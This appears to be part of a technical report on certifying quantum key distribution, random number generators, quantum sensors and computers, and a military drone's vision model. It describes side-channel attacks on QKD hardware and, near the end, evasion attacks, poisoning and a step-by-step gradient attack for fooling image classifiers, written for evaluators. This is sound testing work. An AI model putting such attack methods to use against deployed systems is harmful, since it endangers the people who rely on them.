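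An attacker can also inject light into the sender's laser, which may alter the phase, intensity or wavelength of its pulses. Makarov and colleagues calculate that only about 40 picowatts of a 100-watt beam at the normal operating wavelength would reach QRate's laser, far too little to have an effect. Violet light is a greater concern because as little as 3 nanowatts can change how a modulator works. In the simplest design that Tan and colleagues measured, about a third of a nanowatt could reach the modulator, and the protection weakens rapidly at shorter wavelengths.

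High-power light may also weaken the isolators that protect the equipment. Makarov and colleagues report that 3.4 watts of laser light temporarily reduced one isolator's isolation from 37 to about 17 decibels. At higher power, the isolators they tested failed completely and blocked light in both directions, which stops the link but exposes no key. They recommend adding a sacrificial isolator at the sender's exit and not counting it towards the total isolation. Since the weakening can be temporary, a laboratory should measure isolation while the laser is on as well as afterwards.

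### Radio emission

The electronics that drive the modulator also emit radio waves, which an attacker could pick up without touching the fibre. Earlier researchers had measured these emissions with probes inside the equipment. Fujiwara, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Vulnerability in QKD Equipment*, tried to measure them from outside. The prototype they used was based on a design by the Japanese company NEC and had no countermeasures against radio emission. They placed commercially available antennas at the equipment rack and 3 metres away, in a chamber that keeps out other signals.

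Almost all the emission came from the sending module, and it depended on which of the four quantum states the module was preparing. At the clock frequency of 1.24 gigahertz, the signal was generally stronger for one setting than for the other. At three times that frequency, it was stronger for a bit value of 0 than for 1. An attacker who could measure both differences for each pulse would have the key.

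To test this, the team made the module send the same state continuously and recorded 512 stretches of signal, each about as long as one pulse period. They trained a simple classifier on these recordings and tested it on the next 512. It identified the four states correctly in 72.7%, 76.7%, 75.8% and 52.2% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The task is harder on a working link, where the state changes at random from pulse to pulse, because an attacker can't use slow differences that build up over many identical pulses. Fujiwara and colleagues do not state the antenna distance for this test, and the waveforms they show come from an antenna right at the rack. The result shows that the module leaks information about the states, but not that an attacker could recover a key from the next room.

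The stronger signals were 12.7 to 36.6 decibels weaker with the door of the shielded rack closed. The average reduction was 21.2 decibels, a factor of about 130. Distance may account for part of this. The text describes both measurements as taken at the rack, but the graph's caption compares an open rack at 0 metres with a closed one at 3 metres. A peak also remained at the clock frequency, where the two settings had differed. The team nevertheless concludes that the rack shuts out the signals useful to an attacker. A certifier should ask for the classification test to be repeated with the door closed to check this conclusion directly.

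Under the basic QKD protection profile, the army would have to arrange this test itself, because the profile leaves radio emission to the site.

### From known attacks to pass criteria

ISO/IEC 23837 turns this research into requirements and tests that a laboratory can apply. Part 1 contains the security requirements for QKD modules in Common Criteria form, so a supplier can copy them into a security target. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2023), describes 24 tests for the parts specific to QKD, each with a procedure and pass/fail criteria.

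| Subject | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 3 | Sending and sorting the quantum states, correcting errors |
| Sender's optics | 9 | Photon numbers, accuracy of the states, isolation, resistance to injected light |
| Receiver's optics | 10 | Blinding, backflash, isolation, recovery time after a click |
| Adjustment procedures | 2 | Whether an attacker can make the detectors unequally sensitive |

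For the conventional network parts of a module, ISO/IEC mainly refers laboratories to existing methods. The standard covers assurance levels from EAL1 to "EAL5+". Its annexes match its optical tests to known attacks, collect the thresholds and explain how to score attack potential. Because the annex of thresholds is informative (not binding), a report that a module "passed the isolation test" should also give the threshold, the security proof behind it and the wavelengths tested.

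Makarov and colleagues object to the scoring. They estimate that every QKD attack they considered requires high attack potential or more, because even the attacks that specialists regard as easy would take a team of experts over six months and purpose-built equipment. This could make weak equipment look strong, because an attack that scores beyond "high" does not count against a module in an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation. The functional tests should reduce this risk, because a receiver that fails the blinding test fails the evaluation regardless of how hard the attack is to build.

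### Preparing a commercial system for certification

Makarov and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a complete product, QRate's prototype for a BB84 link over fibre. QRate supplied design documents, answered questions and received the manuscript for review before publication. Two of the researchers list QRate as an employer or affiliation, so the work was a thorough preparation for certification rather than an independent evaluation.

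Instead of attack potential, the team asked three yes-or-no questions about each weakness: whether it probably exists, whether an attacker could exploit it with today's technology, and whether it would reveal most of the key. Three yeses meant high risk, two medium and fewer low. Of the 15 issues on the list, the team considered two solved and rated four as high risk. One of the four was control by bright light. The others were:

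- **Unequal detectors.** If one detector is more sensitive at a particular moment, an attacker can time the pulses so that it is more likely to click. QRate made the receiver randomly swap which detector stands for 0 and which for 1, so knowing which one clicked no longer reveals the bit.
- **Recovery time.** After a click, a detector cannot register another photon for a few microseconds. If only one detector is recovering, the next click must come from the other, which reveals the bit. QRate's hardware paused both, but one of them slightly late, so the software now discards clicks during a fixed period as well.
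- **Calibration through the fibre.** The modules adjusted their timing and modulators by sending test signals over the fibre, where an attacker could tamper with them. In an extreme case, the attacker could obtain the whole key without causing errors. QRate now calibrates the sender's modulators without using the fibre, one of them only once, at the factory.

The repairs create new things to test. For example, randomly swapping the receiver's detectors creates a secret setting that a Trojan-horse attack could read. Makarov and colleagues found no proof establishing how much isolation the receiver needs.

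They also found no proof that covers all the imperfections together. They considered adding up the corrections for each one, but the theorists they consulted disliked the idea. They chose instead to improve the hardware until each imperfection on its own would reduce the key rate by less than 1%, a limit they call arbitrary. They admit they cannot strictly prove that this is safe. By that rule, the link between the two headquarters would need slightly more isolation, because a leak of 10⁻⁶ reduces its key by about 1.7%. Another 10 decibels of isolation would lower the reduction to about 0.5%.

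The team proposes five test benches for certification, covering the components' behaviour across wavelengths, the control and calibration of detectors, errors in the sender's states, light from the detectors, and laser damage. These benches give an idea of what a laboratory must invest before accepting its first customer.

### An attack on the repaired system

Two of the same researchers later helped find a way around these repairs. Zaitsev, Bizin and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution*, tested two of QRate's detectors with short pulses of different energies. The more energy a pulse had, the earlier the detector clicked, by more than 2 nanoseconds in total. QRate's system assigns clicks to time slots of 3.2 nanoseconds, so an attacker can move a click into an adjacent slot by changing the pulse's energy.

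The proposed attack combines this effect with the recovery time. The attacker times a bright pulse so that a strongly lit detector clicks just before the recovery period ends, so the receiver discards the click. If the same detector gets only the weak light that leaks past the receiver's optics, it clicks slightly later, and the receiver accepts the click as a key bit. The attacker arranges the pulse so that this happens only when the receiver's choices make the accepted bit match the attacker's measurement. The random swapping of detectors helps the attacker, who could otherwise force only one bit value and would probably fail.

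Nobody has carried out this attack on a working link. As a precaution, QRate now assigns a random bit to any click in the first slot after the recovery period. This stops this version of the attack, though Zaitsev and colleagues warn that others may exist. They also noticed that a detector's behaviour depends on the pulses it has recently received. When they sent 100,000 pulses per second instead of 1,000, the estimated error rate from another bright-light attack fell from at least 16.7% to 10.1% for one detector, just below the limit of about 11% above which no key can be produced.

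According to Zaitsev and colleagues, neither the security proofs nor ISO/IEC 23837-2 account for the energy-time effect, so a module could pass every test in the standard and still be vulnerable. By their count, researchers have found about one new attack a year since 2000. A laboratory therefore needs time to search for unknown weaknesses as well as run the listed tests. Alfassi and colleagues propose *quantum fuzzing*, in which testers feed a module unusual inputs and look for unexpected reactions. They argue that it could have revealed the bright-light attack to someone who knew very little about the receiver's design.

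### What has passed so far

Few QKD products have a public record of independent testing, and the available records differ greatly in detail.

| Product | Who examined it | Against what | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavis XG, ID Quantique | South Korea's National Intelligence Service certified it | National tests of software, protocols and optics | The approval and the areas tested |
| ELVIS, Quantum Optics Jena | An independent laboratory | Six attack scenarios under ISO/IEC 23837 | A summary from the company |
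| QRate prototype | Researchers working with the company | 15 known or suspected weaknesses | A detailed analysis, but Russia's certification procedure is classified |

The Korean approval carries the most authority because a government agency backs it. But it is harder for a foreign army to use, because the public account does not list the attacks tried or the values measured. Makarov and colleagues also reported that, at the time of their study, ID Quantique's commercial system used a protocol without a general security proof. A buyer should ask which protocol and which proof the Korean approval covers.

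Quantum Optics Jena's account is more specific about the standard, but its six scenarios cannot be compared directly with the 24 tests in ISO/IEC 23837-2, because one scenario may involve several tests and some of the tests do not suit a system that distributes entangled photons. A buyer would need the full report to know, for example, whether the laboratory tried pulsed blinding or measured isolation at more than one wavelength.

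The company's claim to be first also needs qualifying, because another QKD system, the Clavis XG, had already passed an outside examination and received its certificate in 2025. ELVIS may be the first system based on entangled photons to pass attack tests under ISO/IEC 23837, but this is hard to confirm without a public register of them.

### Why four countries' agencies advise against relying on QKD

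The American, British, French and German security agencies do not recommend relying on QKD in its current form. They object that its hardware is difficult to validate, that it cannot authenticate the two parties by itself, and that it needs special equipment and, over long distances, trusted relay stations. Anyone who can disturb the fibre can also stop the supply of keys. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has declined to endorse QKD for government or military use. In January 2024, the French agency ANSSI and Germany's BSI, together with their Dutch and Swedish counterparts, jointly stated that QKD was suitable only for niche uses and that moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) should come first. BSI certified the QKD protection profile in the same month. The two decisions are compatible because an agency can set requirements for a technology before it trusts any product.

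Supporters reply that QKD protects keys against future advances in computing. Zhang and colleagues stress that the security of PQC depends on the limits of an attacker's computing power, while a sound QKD key stays secret however much computing power an attacker has. This matters for secrets that must last for decades, because an opponent can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a better algorithm. The need for authentication only partly weakens this argument, because an attacker has to break the authentication while the modules are agreeing on a key. Breaking it years later reveals nothing about old keys.

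The advantage is smaller for the two headquarters, however, because they use the keys in ordinary encryption devices, which a future mathematical advance might also defeat. To avoid that risk, they would need a *one-time pad*, which uses one bit of key for every bit of message, so sending video would quickly exhaust their supply. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on the fibre are physical and thus easier to monitor than attacks on conventional networks. But an army would still lose its supply of new keys while it looked for the fault, and the example link would have to fall back on PQC.

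Researchers have also developed protocols that require less trust in the hardware. In *measurement-device-independent* QKD, both headquarters send light to a station between them, which measures whether their bits match without learning what they are. The protocol stays secure even if an enemy runs this station, so attacks on detectors no longer matter. However, both headquarters have a sending module that an attacker can probe. Tan and colleagues found that these modules need more protection than those in an ordinary link, and their calculations used four isolators per module instead of three. They also examined the published designs of two experimental systems and concluded that both needed more isolation and filtering.

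In fully *device-independent* protocols, the two headquarters measure entangled photons and check whether their results are more strongly correlated than any prearranged instructions in the devices could make them. If they are, the security proof guarantees a secret key without describing how the devices work inside. Zaitsev and colleagues note that such approaches require a much more complex system and produce keys at a dramatically lower rate. Lucamarini and colleagues point out that even these protocols assume a protected area that no secret leaves. The correlations would not reveal a module that broadcast its results by radio, so an evaluator would still have to measure its emissions.

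## Checking the performance of quantum random number generators, sensors and computers

The security proof for a QKD link also assumes that the modules choose their bits and settings at random. An attacker who could predict the sender's choices would know the key without touching the fibre. QKD modules therefore depend on a random number generator, often a quantum one, and an evaluator has to check that nobody can predict its output.

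### How much an attacker can guess

Evaluators measure unpredictability as *min-entropy*. If p is the probability of the most likely outcome, the min-entropy is −log₂(p) bits. Suppose a generator's half-silvered mirror sends 52% of the photons to the detector that stands for 1. An attacker's best strategy is always to guess 1, and each output bit has −log₂(0.52) ≈ 0.943 bits of min-entropy. If the output bits are independent, a key with 256 bits of min-entropy requires at least 272 of them.

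The more familiar Shannon entropy is an average over all outcomes, so it can hide a dangerous weakness. NIST's Sonmez Turan describes a faulty generator that produces the all-zero key half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining 128-bit keys. Its Shannon entropy is 65 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit because an attacker who tries the all-zero key first is right half the time.

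Statistical tests on the output easily detect a generator that produces 52% ones. A million of its bits would contain about 520,000 ones, while the count from a fair generator rarely differs from 500,000 by more than 1,500. But a dishonest maker could replace the quantum part with an ordinary encryption algorithm that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key the maker knows. The output would pass every practical statistical test, and the maker could predict all of it.

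A partial failure can be just as hard to see. If electronic noise decides 10% of the bits and has the same 52% bias as the mirror, the proportion of ones stays the same. But an attacker who can predict the noise now guesses each bit correctly with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.568, so each bit carries about 0.82 bits of min-entropy and the key needs 314 raw bits instead of 272. An evaluator can only detect this by studying the device.

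### What the American and German standards require

In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), NIST and BSI staff compare their approaches. They agree that a trustworthy entropy estimate requires knowledge of the physical process and that black-box statistics can only serve as a sanity check.

The American standard is SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, by Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues. The supplier records at least one million samples in each operating environment, plus further data from repeated restarts. A laboratory runs NIST's assessment tool on this data and writes a report, which the FIPS 140-3 validation programme reviews together with the design documents. Because the supplier collects the data, a careful buyer would ask whether the laboratory saw the device produce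 it.

The standard also requires health tests that run inside the product. One of them, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when the same value appears too many times in a row. The limit is

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

where H is the claimed min-entropy per sample, α is the accepted false-alarm probability, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the biased mirror and an α of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the limit is 23 identical bits. A healthy generator that produces a million bits per second would reach this limit every few seconds, so a fast one needs a smaller α. With 2⁻⁴⁰, the limit rises to 44 bits and false alarms come about ten weeks apart.

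Health tests matter because laboratories test so few devices. NIST's Kelsey points out that a laboratory tests the output of one sample, or at best a handful, while a successful product may have millions of copies. Noise sources are fragile, and small differences in manufacturing or temperature can push a source out of its working range.

Germany's AIS 20/31, which BSI revised in *A proposal for: Functionality classes for random number generators* (2024), relies more on physics. For a physical generator, the developer must supply a *stochastic model*, a mathematical description of how the noise arises and how much of it an attacker cannot predict. For the mirror, the model would cover the uneven split, the detectors' different sensitivities, their recovery time after a click and the electronic noise. The evaluator checks the model against the design and measurements. ISO/IEC 20543 (2019),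 a standard for evaluating random bit generators, also requires such a model.

AIS 20/31 lets developers choose their health tests, but they must show that the tests detect both a total failure and a gradual loss of entropy. AIS 20/31 sorts generators into seven classes. Peter and Schindler's *Update of the AIS 20 / 31* advises against making keys directly from the output of class PTG.2. The strongest class, PTG.3, adds cryptographic post-processing. For this class, a developer can claim at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit, according to Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing*.

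The biased mirror falls short of that figure, but post-processing can raise the entropy per bit. If the generator combines its bits in pairs and outputs 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, a 0 appears with probability 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008. Each output bit then carries 0.998 bits of min-entropy, though there are half as many bits. The generator would still not meet PTG.3, which requires cryptographic post-processing.

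A supplier's product page may mix strong and weak evidence. ID Quantique's *Physical Random Number Generator exploiting quantum physics* advertises that the company's Quantis generator passes all statistical tests, including NIST's. This is weak evidence, and NIST no longer uses its old statistical tests, SP 800-22, to validate generators. The page also reports that a French laboratory tested a version of Quantis against AIS 31 and that the French agency ANSSI validated the result, which is much stronger evidence. But the page describes a class, PTG.1, that is not among the seven in the current edition of AIS 31, so a buyer should ask which edition and class the validation covers.

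### Certifying bits from a machine nobody can inspect

All these methods need access to the device. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tried to certify random bits from a quantum computer they reached over the internet and did not trust. The machine was Quantinuum's H2-1, which has 56 qubits. The procedure has four steps:

1. The client generates a random *quantum circuit*, a sequence of operations on the qubits, and sends it to the machine.
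2. The machine runs the circuit, measures the qubits and returns a string of 56 bits. It has too little time for a supercomputer to simulate the circuit accurately.
3. After many rounds, the client picks some of the circuits and uses supercomputers to calculate how likely each returned string was.
4. If the strings score well enough, the client compresses all of them into a shorter, nearly perfect random string.

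The score is the *cross-entropy benchmark*, or XEB:

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1

where n is the number of qubits. A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, because it returns likely strings more often than unlikely ones. Strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0.

The team collected 30,010 strings at an average of 2.154 seconds each. It checked 1,522 of them on four supercomputers and obtained a score of 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer at the time, needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly. Within the permitted average of 2.2 seconds, it could reach a score of only about 0.02, and a machine four times as powerful could reach only about 0.09.

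A cheating server could still mix genuine quantum results with simulated ones. Liu and colleagues calculated that a server with four times Frontier's power would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing with fewer than 1,297 genuine results. This minimum guarantees 71,313 bits of entropy, about 4% of the 1.68 million bits received. If the server had six times Frontier's power, the guaranteed entropy would be zero.

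The calculation assumes that a cheat either runs the quantum computer honestly or simulates the circuits with the best methods known to the client. A faster simulation method would have the same effect as a bigger supercomputer. The team accepts that these assumptions, and an output of about one bit per second, rule out immediate use in products. Checking also took a lot of computing time, since 1,522 circuits at 100 seconds each would occupy all of Frontier for about 42 hours.

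Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, used Quantinuum's newer Helios machine and made cheating harder. The client sent each circuit one layer at a time and revealed only at the end how to measure the qubits. A cheat then had about 30 milliseconds for the simulation instead of two seconds. Light travels 9,000 kilometres in that time, so whoever answered had to be within 4,500 kilometres of the client. The score rose to 0.586 on circuits with 64 qubits. Unlike the first experiment, which needed perfectly random input, this one could turn the output of a poor random source into nearly perfect bits.

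*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certified randomness relies on claims of quantum superiority that nobody can certify. Those claims often extrapolate from small circuits to large ones, and a dishonest supplier could have simulated the small ones. This is a good argument against trusting an extrapolated score, but both Quantinuum experiments used a score calculated from the same circuits that produced the random bits. However, nobody has proved that a much faster method of simulation is impossible.

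The method is of little use for the link between the two headquarters. The strings are unpredictable before they are generated, but the remote machine's operator can read them, so they are not secret. The second experiment solves this by combining the strings with a private source of randomness, which the army would still have to own and protect. A certified generator inside each module is simpler, because the army's evaluators can open and inspect it.

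### Why navigation sensors drift

When an opponent jams satellite signals, an *inertial* system can still navigate by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding up the movement from a known starting point. Its position error grows over time. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant b, the position error after a time t is about ½·b·t². An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the system 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten.

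Noise varies at random from one reading to the next, so averaging 100 independent readings reduces it to a tenth but leaves the constant error unchanged. Calibration against a known reference removes the constant error, but the correction goes out of date as the sensor warms up or ages. Atoms make attractive sensors because every atom of a given kind is identical, although the lasers, mirrors and electronics around them still drift.

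Magnetic and gravity navigation avoid accumulating errors by comparing measurements along the route with a map. Their accuracy depends on the terrain as much as on the sensor. An error of 1 nanotesla shifts the estimated position by about 100 metres where the magnetic field changes by 10 nanotesla per kilometre, but by a kilometre where it changes by only 1 nanotesla per kilometre. A successful trial over one region is therefore weak evidence of accuracy over another with a flatter field or an older map.

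### Testing on a moving vehicle

Vibration is a particular problem for accelerometers that use cold atoms. Laser pulses split each atom's quantum wave into two paths and then recombine them, and an acceleration a shifts the phase of the wave by

φ = k·a·T²

where T is the time between pulses and k depends on the laser's wavelength. For rubidium atoms, k is about 1.6 × 10⁷ per metre. With 10 milliseconds between pulses, the phase completes a full cycle for every 0.004 metres per second squared and the reading repeats. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which is ordinary in a vehicle, spans about 250 cycles, and the sensor alone cannot tell which one it is in. Designers can add a conventional accelerometer to settle this, but the evaluator must then test the combination.

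A vehicle's metal and wiring also disturb its magnetic sensors. An uncorrected disturbance of 50 nanotesla increases the position error in the first example to 5 kilometres. A correction that works on the test flight may fail once the crew loads different equipment or switches on a radio.

DARPA's *Taking quantum sensors out of the lab and into defense platforms* (2025) names vibration and electromagnetic interference as the main obstacles. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs the Robust Quantum Sensors (RoQS) programme to develop sensors that reject both by design. Engineers have so far wrapped sensors in metal or mounted them on vibration-cancelling booms, which the programme's manager, Jonathan Hoffman, called "band-aid" solutions in an interview with Breaking Defense (2025).

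In the first phase of DARPA's programme, the teams build compact sensors that a crew can carry on and off, and test them on a government-supplied helicopter. DARPA chose a helicopter for its strong electromagnetic fields and vibration. ASDNews' *Safran Federal Systems Selected by DARPA for Robust Quantum* (2025) confirms that one contractor's award includes these flights. Testing on a platform chosen by the customer is better than letting each supplier pick a convenient vehicle. Executive Gov reports that Hoffman expects the technology to suit many other platforms. However, a truck or a submarine vibrates at different frequencies and would need its own test.

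In August 2025, the Australian company Q-CTRL (2025) announced two RoQS awards for work with Lockheed Martin. It also said that sea trials aboard the MV Sycamore, an Australian naval vessel, had validated its Ironstone Opal navigation system. According to Q-CTRL, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had given the two companies a contract that March for a prototype inertial system with quantum sensors. Trials at sea are a far better test than trials in a laboratory, but the claim of validation comes from the supplier, and a certifier would need the measured errors and the name of whoever measured them.

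Under any standard, the certifier should check which instrument the system was compared with, because a system "ten times better" than an inertial unit that drifted 10 kilometres is still 1 kilometre off. The certifier should record the true position with satellite navigation, withhold that record from the system under test, and ask for the errors from every run, not just the best one. By the sampling formula used earlier for chips, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 exceeds the error limit takes 59 independent runs, all within that limit. The runs should include cold starts, sharp turns and changes of payload.

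An opponent may also disturb the sensor on purpose. The field of a compact magnet falls with the cube of distance, so a source that adds 1,000 nanotesla at 10 metres adds only 1 nanotesla at 100 metres. Jamming a high-flying aircraft from the ground is therefore impractical, but a device hidden beside a road could mislead a truck. Tampering with the map may be easier, so the army should check the map's hash and signature, just as the drone checks its model file.

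### Computers that outrun the checker

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a quantum computer factors a large number, anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. Today's machines are too small and noisy to factor numbers that would challenge an ordinary computer. The strongest evidence of their power comes from random circuits like those in the Quantinuum experiments. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, concedes that this task is nearly useless in itself.

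Calculating the XEB score requires the ideal probability of each returned string, which no supercomputer can work out once the circuit is too large. Experimenters then estimate the score indirectly, producing evidence that Hangleiter describes as "a proxy of a proxy". They run smaller circuits and extrapolate, or run circuits of the same size whose structure makes them easy to simulate. Quantinuum's researchers also ran a circuit forwards and then backwards and measured how often the machine returned to its starting state.

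Extrapolation is reliable only if errors do not become more common as circuits grow. The Helios score of 0.586 came from circuits with 276 two-qubit gates (operations on pairs of qubits), or an error of about 0.2% per gate if gate errors account for the whole loss. At the same error rate, a circuit with ten times as many gates would score about 0.005. If the error per gate doubled in the larger circuit, the score would be about 0.00002, and a buyer who relied on the extrapolation would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 200.

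Hangleiter nevertheless argues that quantum computers have outperformed classical ones. To his knowledge, researchers have fully simulated only the first of the major random-circuit experiments, which Google published in 2019. Fewer than half of the scientists he informally polled agreed with him. He compares the evidence to that from early tests of quantum physics in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists but left loopholes. Certifiers must allow for dishonest suppliers exploiting such loopholes, even if physicists can reasonably accept them.

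Researchers are looking for tasks that are easy for a quantum computer, hard for a classical one, and possible for a client to check with little computation. *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (2026) proposes circuits with a hidden structure known only to the client. In simulations with eight qubits, the client needed about 10,000 rounds to catch a cheat who used an approximate simulation. The tests used at most ten qubits, too few to show how much computing power a cheat would need to imitate a large machine.

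### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA sends experts to examine the machines and the plans for building them instead of waiting for such a test. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, launched in 2024, aims to determine whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA lists these stages and active participants as of 8 October 2026.

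| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Active participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a useful machine and a plausible way to build it | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Sets out a development plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Works with government experts, who test whether the machine can be built and operated as planned | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

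A company missing from the list has not necessarily failed, because DARPA removes participants from the list between contracts. DARPA also reopened Stage A to newcomers in March 2026 (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026).

Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in October 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had entered earlier through a pilot programme with the same technical goals, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. In Stage C, evaluators examine components and subsystems as the company builds them, according to the programme's then manager, quoted in New Electronics' *DARPA selects companies for the initial stage of its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative*. They can also use federal and state test facilities. The evaluators may therefore find problems years before there is a complete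 machine to test.

IBM said its selection "validates the strength" of its path, and IonQ called its own selection a significant vote of confidence. DARPA is more cautious. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* quotes the initiative's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, as saying that Stage C is where the work begins "moving from plans to proof". IonQ's tests run through 2029, and most of the money depends on future budgets. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, but acknowledges that none may.

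The evaluators have access that no outside scientist gets, and DARPA can approve several companies or none, so it does not have to pick a winner. But it has promised to share its findings with other parts of the US government, not with the public, so an allied army may see only the companies' announcements. DARPA's criterion is also economic, and a machine could justify its cost by simulating chemicals yet be useless for an army's logistics. A military buyer would therefore have to add its own problems, including some whose answers it already knows.

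## Testing AI models against attack and changed conditions

Problems with known answers are easy to find for the drone's model, because any photograph will do if somebody knows which vehicle it shows. Deciding which photographs to use and who should choose them is harder.

### Ordinary change and deliberate attack

Fog, a replacement camera or a bus design newer than the training data can cause a model to make errors. An opponent can also cause errors deliberately by altering pixel values in the video feed, printing a pattern for a truck roof or building a decoy from plywood. The TAID Working Group's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025), written for the European Defence Agency, calls such attacks on a finished model *evasion attacks*. It distinguishes them from poisoned training data and from *oracle attacks*, in which someone sends a model many queries to copy it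 or learn about its training data.

The available tests differ mainly in how somebody chooses the inputs.

| Test | How the inputs are chosen | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random field sample | By chance, from the claimed conditions | A limit on the error rate in those conditions |
| Artificial blur, noise or darkness | From the tester's list | Tolerance of the effects on the list |
| Gradient attack | By a program that searches for errors | These attacks found no error |
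| Patches and decoys in the field | By a team playing the enemy | These objects did not fool the model |
| Certified robustness | Every change within a stated size | No such change alters the label of these pictures |

Careful data preparation can remove conditions that a test should include. GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI for small devices, used a data-quality standard to prepare pictures for a surveillance drone. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team screened one frame in twelve and rejected those with significant motion blur. This helps people label vehicles accurately, but if the test pictures come from the same filtered collection, the test doesn't measure how the model performs when wind shakes the drone.

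### How many buses to test

The claim for the drone's model allows it to label fewer than one bus in 1,000 as an armoured vehicle, with 95% confidence. The formula for sampling chips also works here, and for an error rate of 0.1% it gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

so 2,995 buses without an error are enough. If the evaluator wants to allow one error, the test needs about 4,740 buses, and for two errors about 6,300.

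The short test often rejects good models. A model that mislabels one bus in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 buses without an error. The supplier may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few errors, but both sides must agree beforehand on its length and the number of errors allowed. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a poor model passes. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% passes 5% of the time, so a supplier who submits ten versions with that error rate, each to a fresh test, has a 40% chance that at least one passes.

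The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 2,995 pictures show only 60 buses, about 50 pictures of each. If the model tends to get all pictures of the same bus right or all of them wrong, the evaluator effectively has only 60 trials. That is enough to support a claim that the error rate is below about 5%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

### Results hold for the conditions sampled

Suppose 150 of the 2,995 buses, or 5%, stood in low sun with long shadows. On their own, 150 trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate in low sun is below about 2%. A model that mislabels 2% of buses in low sun and none at other times has an overall error rate of 0.1% in this mix. If the army then flies the drone in a northern winter, where 40% of flights take place in low sun, the overall rate rises to 0.8%, even though neither the model nor the claimed conditions have changed.

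The evaluator can avoid this by requiring enough buses in each important condition. With ten conditions and 2,995 buses in each, the test grows to about 30,000 buses, so somebody has to decide which conditions need separate samples. The TAID Working Group's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) suggests grouping the "infinite test space" into scenarios. Experts propose factors that might make a situation dangerous, look for evidence of a causal link, and use the confirmed causes to define the scenarios. The working group complains that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets. Simulated pictures can fill some gaps, but only after evidence shows that results on them predict results on real pictures.

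Published figures from military trials suggest how much changed conditions can reduce accuracy. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven system, which fell to about 30% in snow. In 2021, a US Air Force general told Defense One about an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. These are officials' summaries without sample sizes, so they cannot support a precise comparison. The Air Force case is still a good reason to test confidence scores as well as labels, particularly if an operator will use the scores to decide which labels to check.

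This arithmetic does not apply when an opponent chooses the input. If the model errs on one arrangement of paint in a million, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an opponent who finds it can put it on every vehicle. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, some hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, so further tests with walking people would not have revealed the weakness.

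### Searching for errors with the gradient

The evaluator therefore has to search for bad inputs as an opponent would. An evaluator who has the model's weights can use the gradient for the pixels:

1. Take a picture that the model labels correctly and set a limit on the change, for instance 8 of the 255 brightness levels for each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
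3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat, and start again from several random points near the original picture.

If any altered picture gets a wrong label, the model has failed on that original.

This search can shift a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose raising any one of them from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) would change the gap between the model's numbers for "bus" and "armoured vehicle" by 0.01, some upwards and some downwards. Random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the gap by about 0.03. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change so that the effects add up, the gap shifts by 3.9. A model can therefore pass a noise test easily and still fail against an attack with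 changes of the same size.

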